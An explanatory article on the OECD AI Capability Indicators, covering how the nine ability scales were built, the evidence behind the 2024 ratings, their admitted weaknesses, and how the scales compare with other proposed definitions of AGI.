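# The OECD AI Capability Indicators: rating AI on five-level scales of nine human abilities

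## What the indicators are and how the scales were built

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales for comparing what artificial intelligence (AI) can do with what people can do. Each scale covers one broad human ability, such as language, vision or handling objects. It runs from level 1, for things machines have done reliably for years, to level 5, for AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on economic and social policy, released the scales on 3 June 2025 in the report *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The OECD also rated the best AI available in November 2024 on each scale, and all nine ratings were level 2 or 3.

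The OECD wrote the scales for policy makers, who need to know what AI means for work and schooling but mostly cannot interpret AI researchers' technical results. It called this first version a beta and asked researchers and governments for criticism. The OECD uses "ability" for a basic kind of thing that humans can do and "capability" for a basic kind of thing that AI can do.

### From adult literacy tests to nine scales

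The OECD is best known in education for PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which has tested 15-year-olds around the world for 25 years. The indicators were developed by the AI and Future of Skills team in the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, with support from the German labour ministry. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page, the guiding questions are which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop them.

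The project grew out of a pilot in which experts judged how AI would do on the literacy test of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, wrote in the foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) that in the pilot, which he dated to 2017, AI already outperformed most adults at basic information processing. He added that such skills are a small part of what people can do. For the 2021 volume, the team therefore commissioned psychologists and computer scientists to review existing classifications and tests of skill, from models of cognitive ability to German vocational examinations and AI competitions.

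The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* covers the next phase, in which the team tried out possible sources of evidence. Experts judged whether AI could pass reading, mathematics and science tests written for people. They also rated it on the practical examinations that certify workers for occupations, and worked out how to select good tests from AI research and combine them into single indicators. The team also tried different ways of collecting judgements. Some studies used small group discussions, while the PISA study relied more on numerical ratings from a larger pool of experts.

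A longer technical report followed the beta report, probably in November 2025. The project's publication list includes a 243-page volume dated 14 November, and a library record for the technical report, OECD (2025), gives almost the same length, 245 pages. In June, however, the OECD had described the technical report as a companion released at the same time as the beta report. The technical report details all nine scales and adds a draft of a tenth, on consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta report. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary for a European Union website on digital skills, therefore counts ten indicators, although the published set of ratings has nine.

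### Why abilities, and why not just test scores

Economists who study automation usually break occupations down into tasks, because a new technology may take over one part of a job and leave the rest alone. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the method chapter of the OECD's beta report, calls this approach a major innovation for labour economics but explains why it is a poor way to describe AI. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for anyone to take in. A single task also usually draws on several skills, which a given AI technique may affect quite differently, so a rating for the whole task doesn't show which skills have advanced and which are holding AI back.

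Basic abilities are few by comparison. They also change little over time, so a scale that ends at human performance should stay usable while AI improves. But the abilities are abstract, and employers don't hire for "problem solving" in general, so the nine ratings still have to be mapped to actual jobs.

The obvious alternative was benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks yield exact scores, but hardly anyone can say what the scores mean. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the team's account of the project, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. That score doesn't show which human abilities the model can replicate, or whether it is ready for use throughout the economy. According to the OECD, even AI researchers are unsure how benchmark results relate to performance in real situations.

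Human tests are more familiar, but they mislead in another way when a machine takes them. ChatGPT can outperform most students on PISA, but a minister can't infer from this whether AI could manage a rowdy classroom, place a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract, to use the OECD team's examples. PISA measures skills that matter for a teenager's later life, and its designers could assume many other abilities that every teenager has but a computer may lack. The OECD has only occasionally used such tests as evidence about AI, and values them mainly as models for new tests. In the long term, it wants to create a set of tests designed for AI, "a PISA for AI".

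### Building the scales

The team derived its nine domains from human psychology. Six are mental or social: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; and critical thinking and metacognition, which means judging one's own reasoning and knowledge. The other three concern the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. Robotic intelligence differs from the other domains because the team defines it as how a machine coordinates the full range of the other abilities when acting on its own in the physical world.

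Specialists in each domain then wrote its scale. They first chose dimensions, the ways in which a task can be easier or harder for AI. The language scale has six: the meaning a system can handle, the forms of input and output (such as text and speech), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. Each level specifies a position on every dimension.

Level 1 covers long-solved problems, on which machines are often faster and more accurate than people. Level 5 is full human equivalence. The OECD wanted each level to differ in kind from the one below, whereas a benchmark would show only a higher score. On the creativity scale, for example, output at level 1 is merely useful, at level 2 it is also novel, and at level 3 it is surprising as well. At level 4 the system refines its work to suit a context, and at level 5 it decides for itself what to make and why. The OECD's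 sample tasks for three of the scales show how the levels get harder.

| Level | Language | Creativity | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keyword-based web search | Substituting an ingredient in a recipe | Moving cereal boxes from pre-taught locations |
| 2 | Parsing the grammar of sentences | Painting a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters | Picking up toy blocks and putting them in a container |
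| 3 | Scoring essays | Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy | Setting a table for a meal |
| 4 | Dialogue | Writing a funny, personal and fitting wedding speech | Unloading a dishwasher |
| 5 | Describing videos automatically | Writing an internationally bestselling autobiographical book | Helping a person dress |

These tasks illustrate the levels, and a system does not reach a level just by performing one of them. ChatGPT could hold dialogues in 2024 but was not rated 4 in language, because that level also includes handling all forms of input and learning continuously.

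José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen built the metacognition scale differently. Its levels grade tasks by how much self-monitoring they demand, without reference to AI or humans. They estimated this demand for each question in a set of benchmarks, then compared the estimates with how well language models did.

None of the scales goes beyond level 5. The OECD distinguishes AI that does what humans do but faster or more accurately, which it calls quantitatively superhuman, from AI that does things outside human ability. It may add the second kind in a future version.

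After writing the levels, the authors looked for evidence to place existing AI systems on them. Formal tests that both people and machines can take would have been ideal, but many areas have no such tests. The authors used benchmarks where they could, along with competitions and analyses of individual systems, and filled the remaining gaps with their own judgement. Nobody disputes level 1, and the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but many of the capabilities at the higher levels have no solid measure, so the experts estimated them.

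The OECD gives several figures for the number of people involved. In the executive summary it counts 32 people who wrote the technical chapters and 25 reviewers, a total of 57, which explains the phrase "over 50 experts". The 32 are the same people named on the nine scales. The "core group of 30" in the method chapter is probably mostly the same people, with the number rounded or taken from an earlier count. In the acknowledgements the OECD thanks 33 developers. The additional one is Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness and may well have worked on the tenth scale. The OECD also thanks 33 people for "reviews or advice", which is more than the 25 reviewers, so some of them must have only given advice.

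The number of authors varied by scale. Fourteen of the 32 worked on social interaction, while Elena Messina wrote the manipulation scale alone and Christian Lebiere wrote the knowledge, learning and memory scale alone.

### What a rating means

The experts rated AI on each scale at the highest level where its performance is robust and reliable. How much of a level AI must master is less clear, because the OECD states the rule in two ways. According to *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the opening chapter of the beta report, a system must have "most aspects" of the capability described at that level. In the method chapter, the OECD writes that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level, but that a specific system may lack some of them.

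The difference affects the language rating of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce and interpret language from large amounts of text. The OECD experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. LLMs could not do well-formed analytical reasoning or keep learning while in use, and they tended to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact. But they met most of the other requirements for level 3, so the experts gave them a 3. A strict all-aspects rule would have given them a 2. The experts therefore applied the looser rule to language, and it is the safer one to assume when reading the other ratings.

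Each rating describes the state of the art across the whole field of AI. The experts considered LLMs, robots, symbolic AI (software that works by explicit rules and logic), and hybrids of rules and learned patterns, and the best performer on each scale set the rating. LLMs set the rating for language, planning software for problem solving, and the game-playing program AlphaZero for creativity. No single system achieved all nine ratings in 2024. Systems at the same level can have little in common. GPT-4o, then a leading LLM, and AIBO, a social robot made by Sony, were both at level 2 in social interaction, GPT-4o largely for its social memory and AIBO for having a body and some basic perception.

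The OECD warns that the clustering of all nine ratings at 2 and 3 is an indirect consequence of how the authors drew the scales. For each field, they set out the main developments from the past to a hypothetical future of human equivalence, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the outstanding ones at the upper levels. If level 1 is for long-solved problems and levels 4 and 5 are mostly for problems that are still difficult for AI, current AI has to land at 2 or 3. The ratings are therefore not a finding that AI is about halfway to human performance.

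A 3 in vision and a 3 in creativity need not represent equal progress, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The OECD team writes that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales". The ratings support the claim that AI fell short of human equivalence in 2024, but they cannot show by how much. The descriptions of the levels are more informative than the numbers because they record what the experts thought AI could and could not do reliably. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with those descriptions, about the state of the art in 2024 and about which capabilities belong at which level.

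### Peer review and admitted weaknesses

In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales. Some assessed whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others examined single scales in their own field. The reviewers, advisers and scale authors were a fairly close-knit group. Seven of the 33 people the OECD thanks for reviews or advice had written chapters for the project's 2021 volume, as had six of the scale authors.

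The OECD says the review identified the limitations listed in its method chapter, so they are the best guide to what the reviewers objected to. The first is uneven evidence. Researchers have tested language and vision for decades, but social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments. Even the scales that do have tests differ widely. The OECD could draw on thousands of tests for language, while Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, none of which comprehensively covered levels 4 or 5.

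Another weakness is that the human standard for level 5 varies between scales, when it ought to be the same on all of them. In creativity, level 5 means work on a par with world-class creators, and the general population is at level 4. In manipulation, the standard is a skilled human working under strict time constraints, and in vision it is human vision. An AI that matched ordinary people would therefore rate a 5 in vision but only a 4 in creativity.

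The scales also overlap. The social interaction scale includes aspects of language, problem solving and physical embodiment, and an AI at level 4 in problem solving must be able to build rapport with its users. A single advance in reading people's intentions could raise several ratings at once. Because the nine ratings are not independent measurements, adding or averaging them would count some capabilities more than once.

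Separate groups wrote the scales, and where the scales overlap, they can put similar abilities at different levels. For example, the knowledge, learning and memory scale puts overcoming hallucination at level 5. Critical thinking, which is relevant to the same problem, is also at level 5 on the language scale, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is and says that future versions may need to harmonise these views. Until then, the same improvement could count towards level 3 on one scale and towards level 5, full human equivalence, on another.

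The OECD used the reviewers' comments to refine the scales before release. In the beta report, it listed a more consistent human baseline, the overlaps, and the treatment of multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs work together, as further work. It also opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks for its expert group to vet, and it returned to feedback from computer scientists and policy makers in the technical report. The indicators were still in beta in early 2026, when the team asked for more benchmarks and evaluations in the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*.

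## The evidence behind the nine ratings

In November 2024, the OECD's experts rated AI at level 3 on four scales and level 2 on the other five. The table gives each rating, the systems it was based on, and what AI would have needed to do to reach the next level.

| Scale | Rating | Systems that earned it | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Interpreting context, handling all forms of input and output, learning continuously |
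| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Refining work through repeated attempts until it suits its context |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and related generative AI | Learning from interaction with the world, noticing gaps in its own knowledge |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised applications, such as vision systems for high-end self-driving vehicles | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects, improving from feedback |
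| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's AIBO robot | Reading body language, inferring intentions, managing simple group situations |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, such as planning software | Turning problems described in everyday language into structured models |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs | Integrating unfamiliar information, evaluating its own knowledge |
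| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Working amid moderate clutter with objects of varying shape, size and weight |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Doing multi-step tasks and collaborating with people reliably |

Some ratings in this table deserve more trust than others, even when the scores are the same, because the experts reached them in different ways. They had tests for language, metacognition, manipulation and problem solving, though the tests were not always good. The vision specialists graded a sample of working applications. For creativity, social interaction and knowledge, the specialists mostly examined a handful of AI systems. The robotics specialists held workshops and interviewed other researchers.

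### Tests: language, metacognition and manipulation

There are thousands of language tests, so Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro reviewed a sample. They covered half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers usually sort the field, such as translation, dialogue and answering questions. For each type, they looked at one or more major benchmarks or "shared tasks", which researchers develop together to compare their systems and track progress. Performance on a shared task often matched one of the five levels.

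This evidence is broad, but the OECD notes that the level a task corresponds to may change when researchers make the task harder as AI improves. AI systems can therefore improve without scoring higher on a shared task. The benchmarks also have linguistic and cultural biases, so they are a poor guide to how AI handles less widely studied languages. This matters for the rating because level 4 includes languages with little training text.

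Test scores alone also could not settle GPT-4o's borderline rating of 3. The model had wide knowledge of the world, worked in many languages, and improved when its developers trained it further. But it could not keep learning while in use, a limitation that comes from how developers build LLMs and that no translation score would reveal. The experts had to decide how much this limitation should count. Apple's Siri was easier to rate. The OECD put it low in level 2, with weaker knowledge, reasoning and language skills than ChatGPT.

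The overview chapter gives too favourable a picture of language AI in 2024. In its short description of level 3, the OECD credits AI with "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", but the full description in the chapter on the scales mentions only "some forms of" logic and social reasoning. The full description fits better with the experts' complaint that GPT-4o could not do well-formed analytical reasoning.

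For metacognition, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen used test results more carefully, rating each question by how much self-monitoring it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains why an average score is not enough. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that average does not predict whether it will solve a particular question, even one known to be very easy or very hard. If researchers rate the questions first, they can see at what level of demand a model begins to fail.

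Hernández-Orallo and Chen tested this on three benchmarks. Known Unknowns tests whether a model can tell if a fact is likely to be knowable. Evaluating Information Essentiality tests whether it can identify the information it needs to answer a question. VitaminC tests reasoning about conflicting evidence. They then added general-purpose benchmarks for comparison, to check that their questions were sensitive to metacognition and not just difficult.

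The method is sound, but the evidence is narrow. The OECD names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the models, although the newer GPT-4o already existed when the experts settled the ratings. All three benchmarks consist of written questions, whereas the scale's examples are practical tasks. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to "an eclipse or similar" and e-mail it to someone called Jason. The task requires deciding which names are similar enough and working out whether the assistant can get into the e-mail system. A model could be good at spotting unknowable facts and still do this task badly.

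The levels are also not based on human data, so nothing in the method ties level 5 to what people can do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) offers a remedy by using human test results to calibrate 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge. Each level then corresponds to a share of people who would succeed, from nearly everyone at level 0 to a tiny fraction at level 5. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a looser version, in which rough population shares guided the wording of the levels. It still does not treat a 4 in working memory as equivalent to a 4 in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want.

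The OECD's two chapters describe the metacognition result differently. In the chapter on the scales, leading LLMs "generally perform at levels 2-3". In the overview, they typically perform at level 2, which is also the published rating. If the models managed level 2 consistently but level 3 only some of the time, the lower rating is probably due to the rule that performance must be reliable. But the experts rounded the borderline language result up to 3, so the difference between the language and metacognition ratings may be partly due to rounding.

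There are few physical tests of manipulation, and few of them have public rankings that track several robots over time. Elena Messina's 11 benchmark tasks were useful mainly for the lower levels, where the differences are quite concrete. A level 1 robot picks up simple rigid objects from places its operators have taught it. At level 2, the objects can lie anywhere within a set region, and some can be pliable. A level 3 robot picks its target out of moderate clutter and can handle reflective or slippery surfaces.

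Factory arms received a rating of 2 because they did well on defined tasks in controlled settings but struggled with fragile or irregular objects in unstructured spaces. The lack of comprehensive tests for levels 4 and 5 probably had little effect on such a low rating, but it would be a serious problem for the makers of a better robot, who would have no agreed way to show that it had reached level 4.

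### Problem solving: planners against language models

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen listed five to ten AI benchmarks for each level of the problem-solving scale. They also listed human tests that researchers could adapt for AI, and examples of AI systems where any existed. But the OECD explains the rating by comparing types of AI and gives no benchmark scores.

The 2 went to symbolic AI, including planning software. To plan deliveries for a firm with three vans and forty parcels, a programmer first describes in a formal language where each van and parcel is and where each parcel must go. The programmer also defines the possible actions. "Load", for instance, requires a van and a parcel to be in the same place, and puts the parcel in the van. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. If the description is right, the plan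 will work, and on large problems like this a planner far outperforms a person. The OECD calls such systems superhuman in well-defined domains, such as logistics.

Suppose the manager writes, "Get the sofa to Mrs Khan before she leaves for work, and don't send the big van down her street." A symbolic planner can't use that sentence until someone infers a deadline, looks up the street, and turns the request into facts and actions. At level 3, the OECD requires AI to translate informal descriptions into structured models, which is why symbolic AI stopped at level 2.

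LLMs had the opposite profile. They could take in the manager's message, which is a level 3 skill, but the experts judged them brittle and "more at level 1" in the kinds of problem they could handle. The OECD attributes the brittleness to hallucination. For example, an LLM might produce a fluent delivery schedule in which one van is in two places at once. The OECD found a similar split in socially interactive agents, which communicated at level 3 but handled problems at level 1. In its blog post about the indicators, the OECD team puts LLMs at level 1 for problem solving, which leaves out their level 3 skill.

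Independent tests support the judgement that LLMs were unreliable planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine LLMs, including OpenAI's o1, with Fast Downward, an established symbolic planner. The LLMs did well on simpler tasks but were inconsistent, and they struggled when a plan had to coordinate many resources. In many domains the symbolic planner guaranteed a plan that could be carried out. The paper recommends combining the two. In the delivery example, an LLM could translate the manager's message and a planner could work out the route, though this hybrid would still fail whenever the LLM mistranslated the message.

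It is harder to see why planners earned even a 2. In its full description of level 1, the OECD mentions logical constraints, planning and scheduling, which is what planners do. Level 2 adds qualitative reasoning, such as envisioning how a physical system might change from one state to another. The OECD does not explain in the beta report how planning software meets that description. It may have given planners credit for far exceeding human ability, but it also says that machines often exceed human speed and accuracy at level 1.

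The judgement on LLMs was also the one most likely to become outdated quickly. The experts considered a preview of o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but thought it was still too brittle for a rating of 3. They left its successor o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both released in 2025, for later analysis.

### A sample of applications: vision

The vision scale has the most transparent evidence of the nine. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead graded 120 applications from a database of more than 600 computer vision applications. Half were at level 2, and many were at levels 1 and 3. Only three reached level 4, and none reached level 5.

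The scale mainly measures how much variation a system can cope with, so an application can work well and still get a low grade. A barcode scanner that almost never makes a mistake is at level 1 because it does one thing under fixed conditions. The 120 applications are also not a cross-section of the field. They were deliberately chosen because they performed their task fairly robustly, which probably makes computer vision look somewhat better than it was.

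The sample also shows how much a rating can differ from typical performance. The typical application would have been rated 2, but the OECD wanted the rating to reflect the highest level with robust performance. It did not give a 4 because it judged the few systems with level 4 capabilities too limited and unreliable.

As a cross-check, the authors also assessed 32 component capabilities, such as detecting objects, analysing motion and learning from what a camera records. A third were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, and a few were at level 4 or below level 1. The authors based these judgements on their own literature review, a survey of computer scientists, and answers from ChatGPT. The OECD considers that the sample and the component judgements both support a rating of 3.

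The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two exercises were not independent. The same three authors wrote the scale, analysed the applications and reviewed the literature. ChatGPT is the weakest of the sources. An LLM's answers about the state of computer vision come largely from what people have written about it, so they partly repeat the literature review and may also contain hallucinations. The survey was the best protection against the authors' own blind spots.

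Direct tests of component capabilities would be stronger evidence than opinions about them. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tests general-purpose models on 34 vision capabilities with 55 benchmarks. A single level would hide how uneven the results are. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, scored above the human figure on visual mathematics (92.5 against 78.7) but below it on counting objects in images (82.7 against 94.0).

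### Example systems: social interaction, creativity and knowledge

Social interaction is hard to test, partly because people tend to believe an AI system is responding to them socially even when it isn't, as the OECD points out. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence, so the specialists instead described several well-known systems on seven dimensions. Three concern the social setting: whether the system has a body, what it remembers of earlier encounters, and whether it has a stable identity. The other four are skills in communication, emotion, perception and social problem solving.

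In the profiles, GPT-4o and AIBO differ in more than memory and embodiment. GPT-4o was better at solving social problems, and AIBO had a basic identity. But the specialists chose these systems because they were familiar and illustrated the scale, so a less famous robot might have done better. The OECD is also inconsistent about memory. It credits GPT-4o with "strong social memory skills", then lists limited social memory, which makes conversations disjointed, among the problems AI has yet to overcome. GPT-4o's memory may have been strong only compared with other systems at level 2.

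Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, who wrote the creativity scale, had no comprehensive benchmark either. Existing tests mostly measured whether output was effective and varied, which is enough only for the lower levels, so the pair collected examples of AI systems and the kinds of creativity each could produce. AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself, was the clearest evidence for a rating of 3. It found efficient strategies that human players had not expected, and because it did not learn from human games, nobody could object that it was only recombining human ideas.

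AlphaZero is a narrow basis for the rating, though, because it was placed at level 3 almost entirely for its surprising play. Level 3 also includes integrating ideas across domains, and one of its sample tasks is arguing a point successfully in a political debate. A program that plays board games can do neither.

The chapters are most clearly inconsistent on whether LLMs can produce surprising outputs. In the overview, the OECD calls LLMs typical level 2 systems because they learn from human text and cannot produce anything substantially distinct from existing knowledge. In the chapter on the scales, the OECD first writes that novelty and surprise are "apparent in recent foundational models", which include LLMs. That would put LLMs at level 3. A paragraph later, it writes that most generative AI systems struggle to produce surprising outputs.

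Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, have since taken the more generous view. They argue that LLM-based agents, which use tools and act over many steps, already produce results that are valuable, novel and surprising, the three conditions for level 3. They also draw a distinction that probably explains the earlier contradiction. Following the creativity theorist Margaret Boden, they separate three ways of being creative: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what is possible within an existing style, and transforming the style so that previously inconceivable ideas become possible. They think LLM agents can do the first two but not the third. An LLM could therefore surprise people with an unexpected combination without ever changing how anyone paints or does physics.

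Franceschelli and Musolesi base their case against transformational creativity on how LLMs are designed. They argue that a model that predicts likely human text stays within the bounds of human thought. This is weaker evidence than a test result would be. They concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open problem and perhaps an unsolvable one, so it is hard to see what result would prove them wrong. They also note that the most creative LLM output depends on careful prompting, so some of the credit belongs to the user. The dispute is about where LLMs stood and doesn't affect the published rating of 3, which AlphaZero would have justified anyway.

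Christian Lebiere relied even more heavily on how systems are designed for the knowledge, learning and memory scale, analysing what kinds of information they can store, retrieve and learn. LLMs were at level 3 because they extract meaning from vast amounts of text and apply it to new situations. But their training ends before people use them, so they could not learn step by step from experience, as level 4 requires. Design is very good evidence for such a limit, because a system with no means of updating its knowledge will not do so, however well it scores on a test.

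It is much poorer evidence of how well a system does what its design allows. Lebiere described measures that could fill this gap, such as how reliably a system finds the memories relevant to a situation and how accurately it generalises, but researchers still have to develop them. The scale's sample tasks are also hard to reconcile with its emphasis on design. Scientific research is a level 5 task, yet Franceschelli and Musolesi report that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, derived a new formula in theoretical physics. An LLM can apparently do some level 5 work without the continuous learning that defines level 4.

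### Workshops and interviews: robotic intelligence

Few benchmarks exist for robots that must combine movement, perception, language and judgement, though the field holds competitions in areas such as complex manufacturing and space exploration. Cherie Ho, Rebecca Martin, Jonathan Francis and Jean Oh reviewed the literature, then used several workshops and interviews to build a consensus among researchers. They placed the best systems "roughly" at level 2.

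The consensus was that robots worked well in structured places with predefined tasks. A delivery robot could find its way around an area already mapped, but had difficulty dealing with people or unexpected changes. The scale grades such situations on six dimensions. Four describe the task: its complexity, how abstractly it is stated, how much social interaction it involves, and what ethical issues it raises. The other two are the complexity of the surroundings and the degree of uncertainty.

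Interviews suit this question because people who build robots know about failures that are never published. But a consensus doesn't provide a success rate, and the OECD does not report how much the researchers disagreed before reaching it. If a new round of workshops produced a rating of 3, it would be hard to tell whether the robots had improved or the OECD had asked more optimistic people.

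## Using the scales to judge claims of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. Companies and researchers disagree on the details, so one laboratory can look at a system and declare that AGI has arrived while another looks at the same system and says AGI is years away. The OECD wants governments to check such claims for themselves. In the method chapter of its beta report, it proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a "possible benchmark" for human-level general intelligence.

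The OECD's main argument is that human abilities barely change. Researchers have to replace an ordinary benchmark once AI systems approach the maximum score, but the OECD expects its framework to stay "stable and informative" until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. This is more convincing for the top of each scale than for the levels below it. The upper levels describe what AI could not yet do, so the scales rely on a guess about the order in which it will advance. If AI advances in a different order, a system may do a level 5 task while failing part of level 4, and no single number will describe it well.

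The level 5 descriptions, taken together, also exceed what any one person can do. According to the OECD's full descriptions, AI at level 5 in language can learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data. At level 5 in social interaction, it has unlimited social memory and fits into any social environment, and at level 5 in creativity, it matches world-class creators. An AI could therefore equal any given person at everything that person does and still fall short of the OECD's benchmark.

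The benchmark is also stricter than the OECD's definition of AGI, which describes it as matching human "cognitive and social abilities", because the manipulation and robotic intelligence scales require physical skill.

### The dispute with Google DeepMind

The OECD presents its proposal as an improvement on the scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). That paper, from Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and concludes that a good one must cover both how well a system performs and how widely.

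Performance has five levels. "Emerging" AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" AI the 90th and "Exceptional" AI the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. It was Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other tasks.

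They deliberately left out physical tasks. They think physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI, although they accept that a system may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks.

The OECD objects that such definitions are abstract and hard to measure. As an example, it says Google DeepMind defines superhuman AGI as a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks. But in the DeepMind paper, Morris and colleagues use that phrase for artificial superintelligence, the top level of their scheme. They consider Competent AGI, which requires only median performance on most cognitive tasks, the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. Researchers can estimate a median by testing a sample of people, but they would struggle to show that nobody alive could beat a machine. The OECD is therefore right that the top level is hard to measure, but that is the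 wrong level to compare with human equivalence.

The missing list of tasks would have been a better target for criticism. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass and whether some are compulsory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that there is no procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. The OECD has an advantage here because it doesn't sell AI.

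The OECD scales are hardly more measurable than levels defined by percentiles, since many of their upper levels have no tests. A percentile at least gives testers a specific result to look for, unlike a description such as "unlimited, adaptive social memory".

The two schemes also treat narrow systems differently. Morris and colleagues classify the game-playing program AlphaZero as Superhuman Narrow AI and put it in a separate column from ChatGPT. The OECD used AlphaZero to rate the whole field of AI at 3 in creativity. Its scale describes what kind of creativity the program shows, which a percentile cannot, but the rating does not show that the program only plays games. Morris and colleagues' two-column split is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees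 instead, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

### Scores, stages and profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten cognitive domains, each worth 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

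*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system at the 100% threshold has no gaps, but lower scores can mislead. For example, a system that could never remember anything new might still score 90%. The OECD avoids this problem by publishing nine separate ratings.

OpenAI's approach is looser. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages of AI: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. The stages describe kinds of product, and an outsider would have trouble deciding when OpenAI had reached one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI separately, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable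 work is physical, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

Google DeepMind has since produced a framework closer to the OECD's nine scales. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention and memory. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave out creativity because they think it may be too hard to isolate and judge objectively.

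The proposed procedure has three steps. Researchers first give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that the system cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they plot the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone in the sample, but the proposal calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that result.

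This is a lower bar than the "skilled adults" of 2023. On a specialised task such as drafting a contract, an AI would outperform the typical school leaver long before the typical lawyer. A footnote in the 2026 paper also acknowledges that the uncertainty around the best score in a human sample is hard to quantify, which supports part of the OECD's complaint about "100% of humans".

The procedure is more exact than the OECD's expert judgement, but much of it does not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to build new tests.

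| Scheme | Human standard | Physical tasks | What would count as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Varies by scale, up to world-class | Required | Level 5 on all nine scales |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill | Not required | At least median performance on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Excluded | 100% across ten domains |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults who have finished upper secondary school | Movement is one form of output | No fixed threshold |

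### AGI without hands, and AGI in nine pieces

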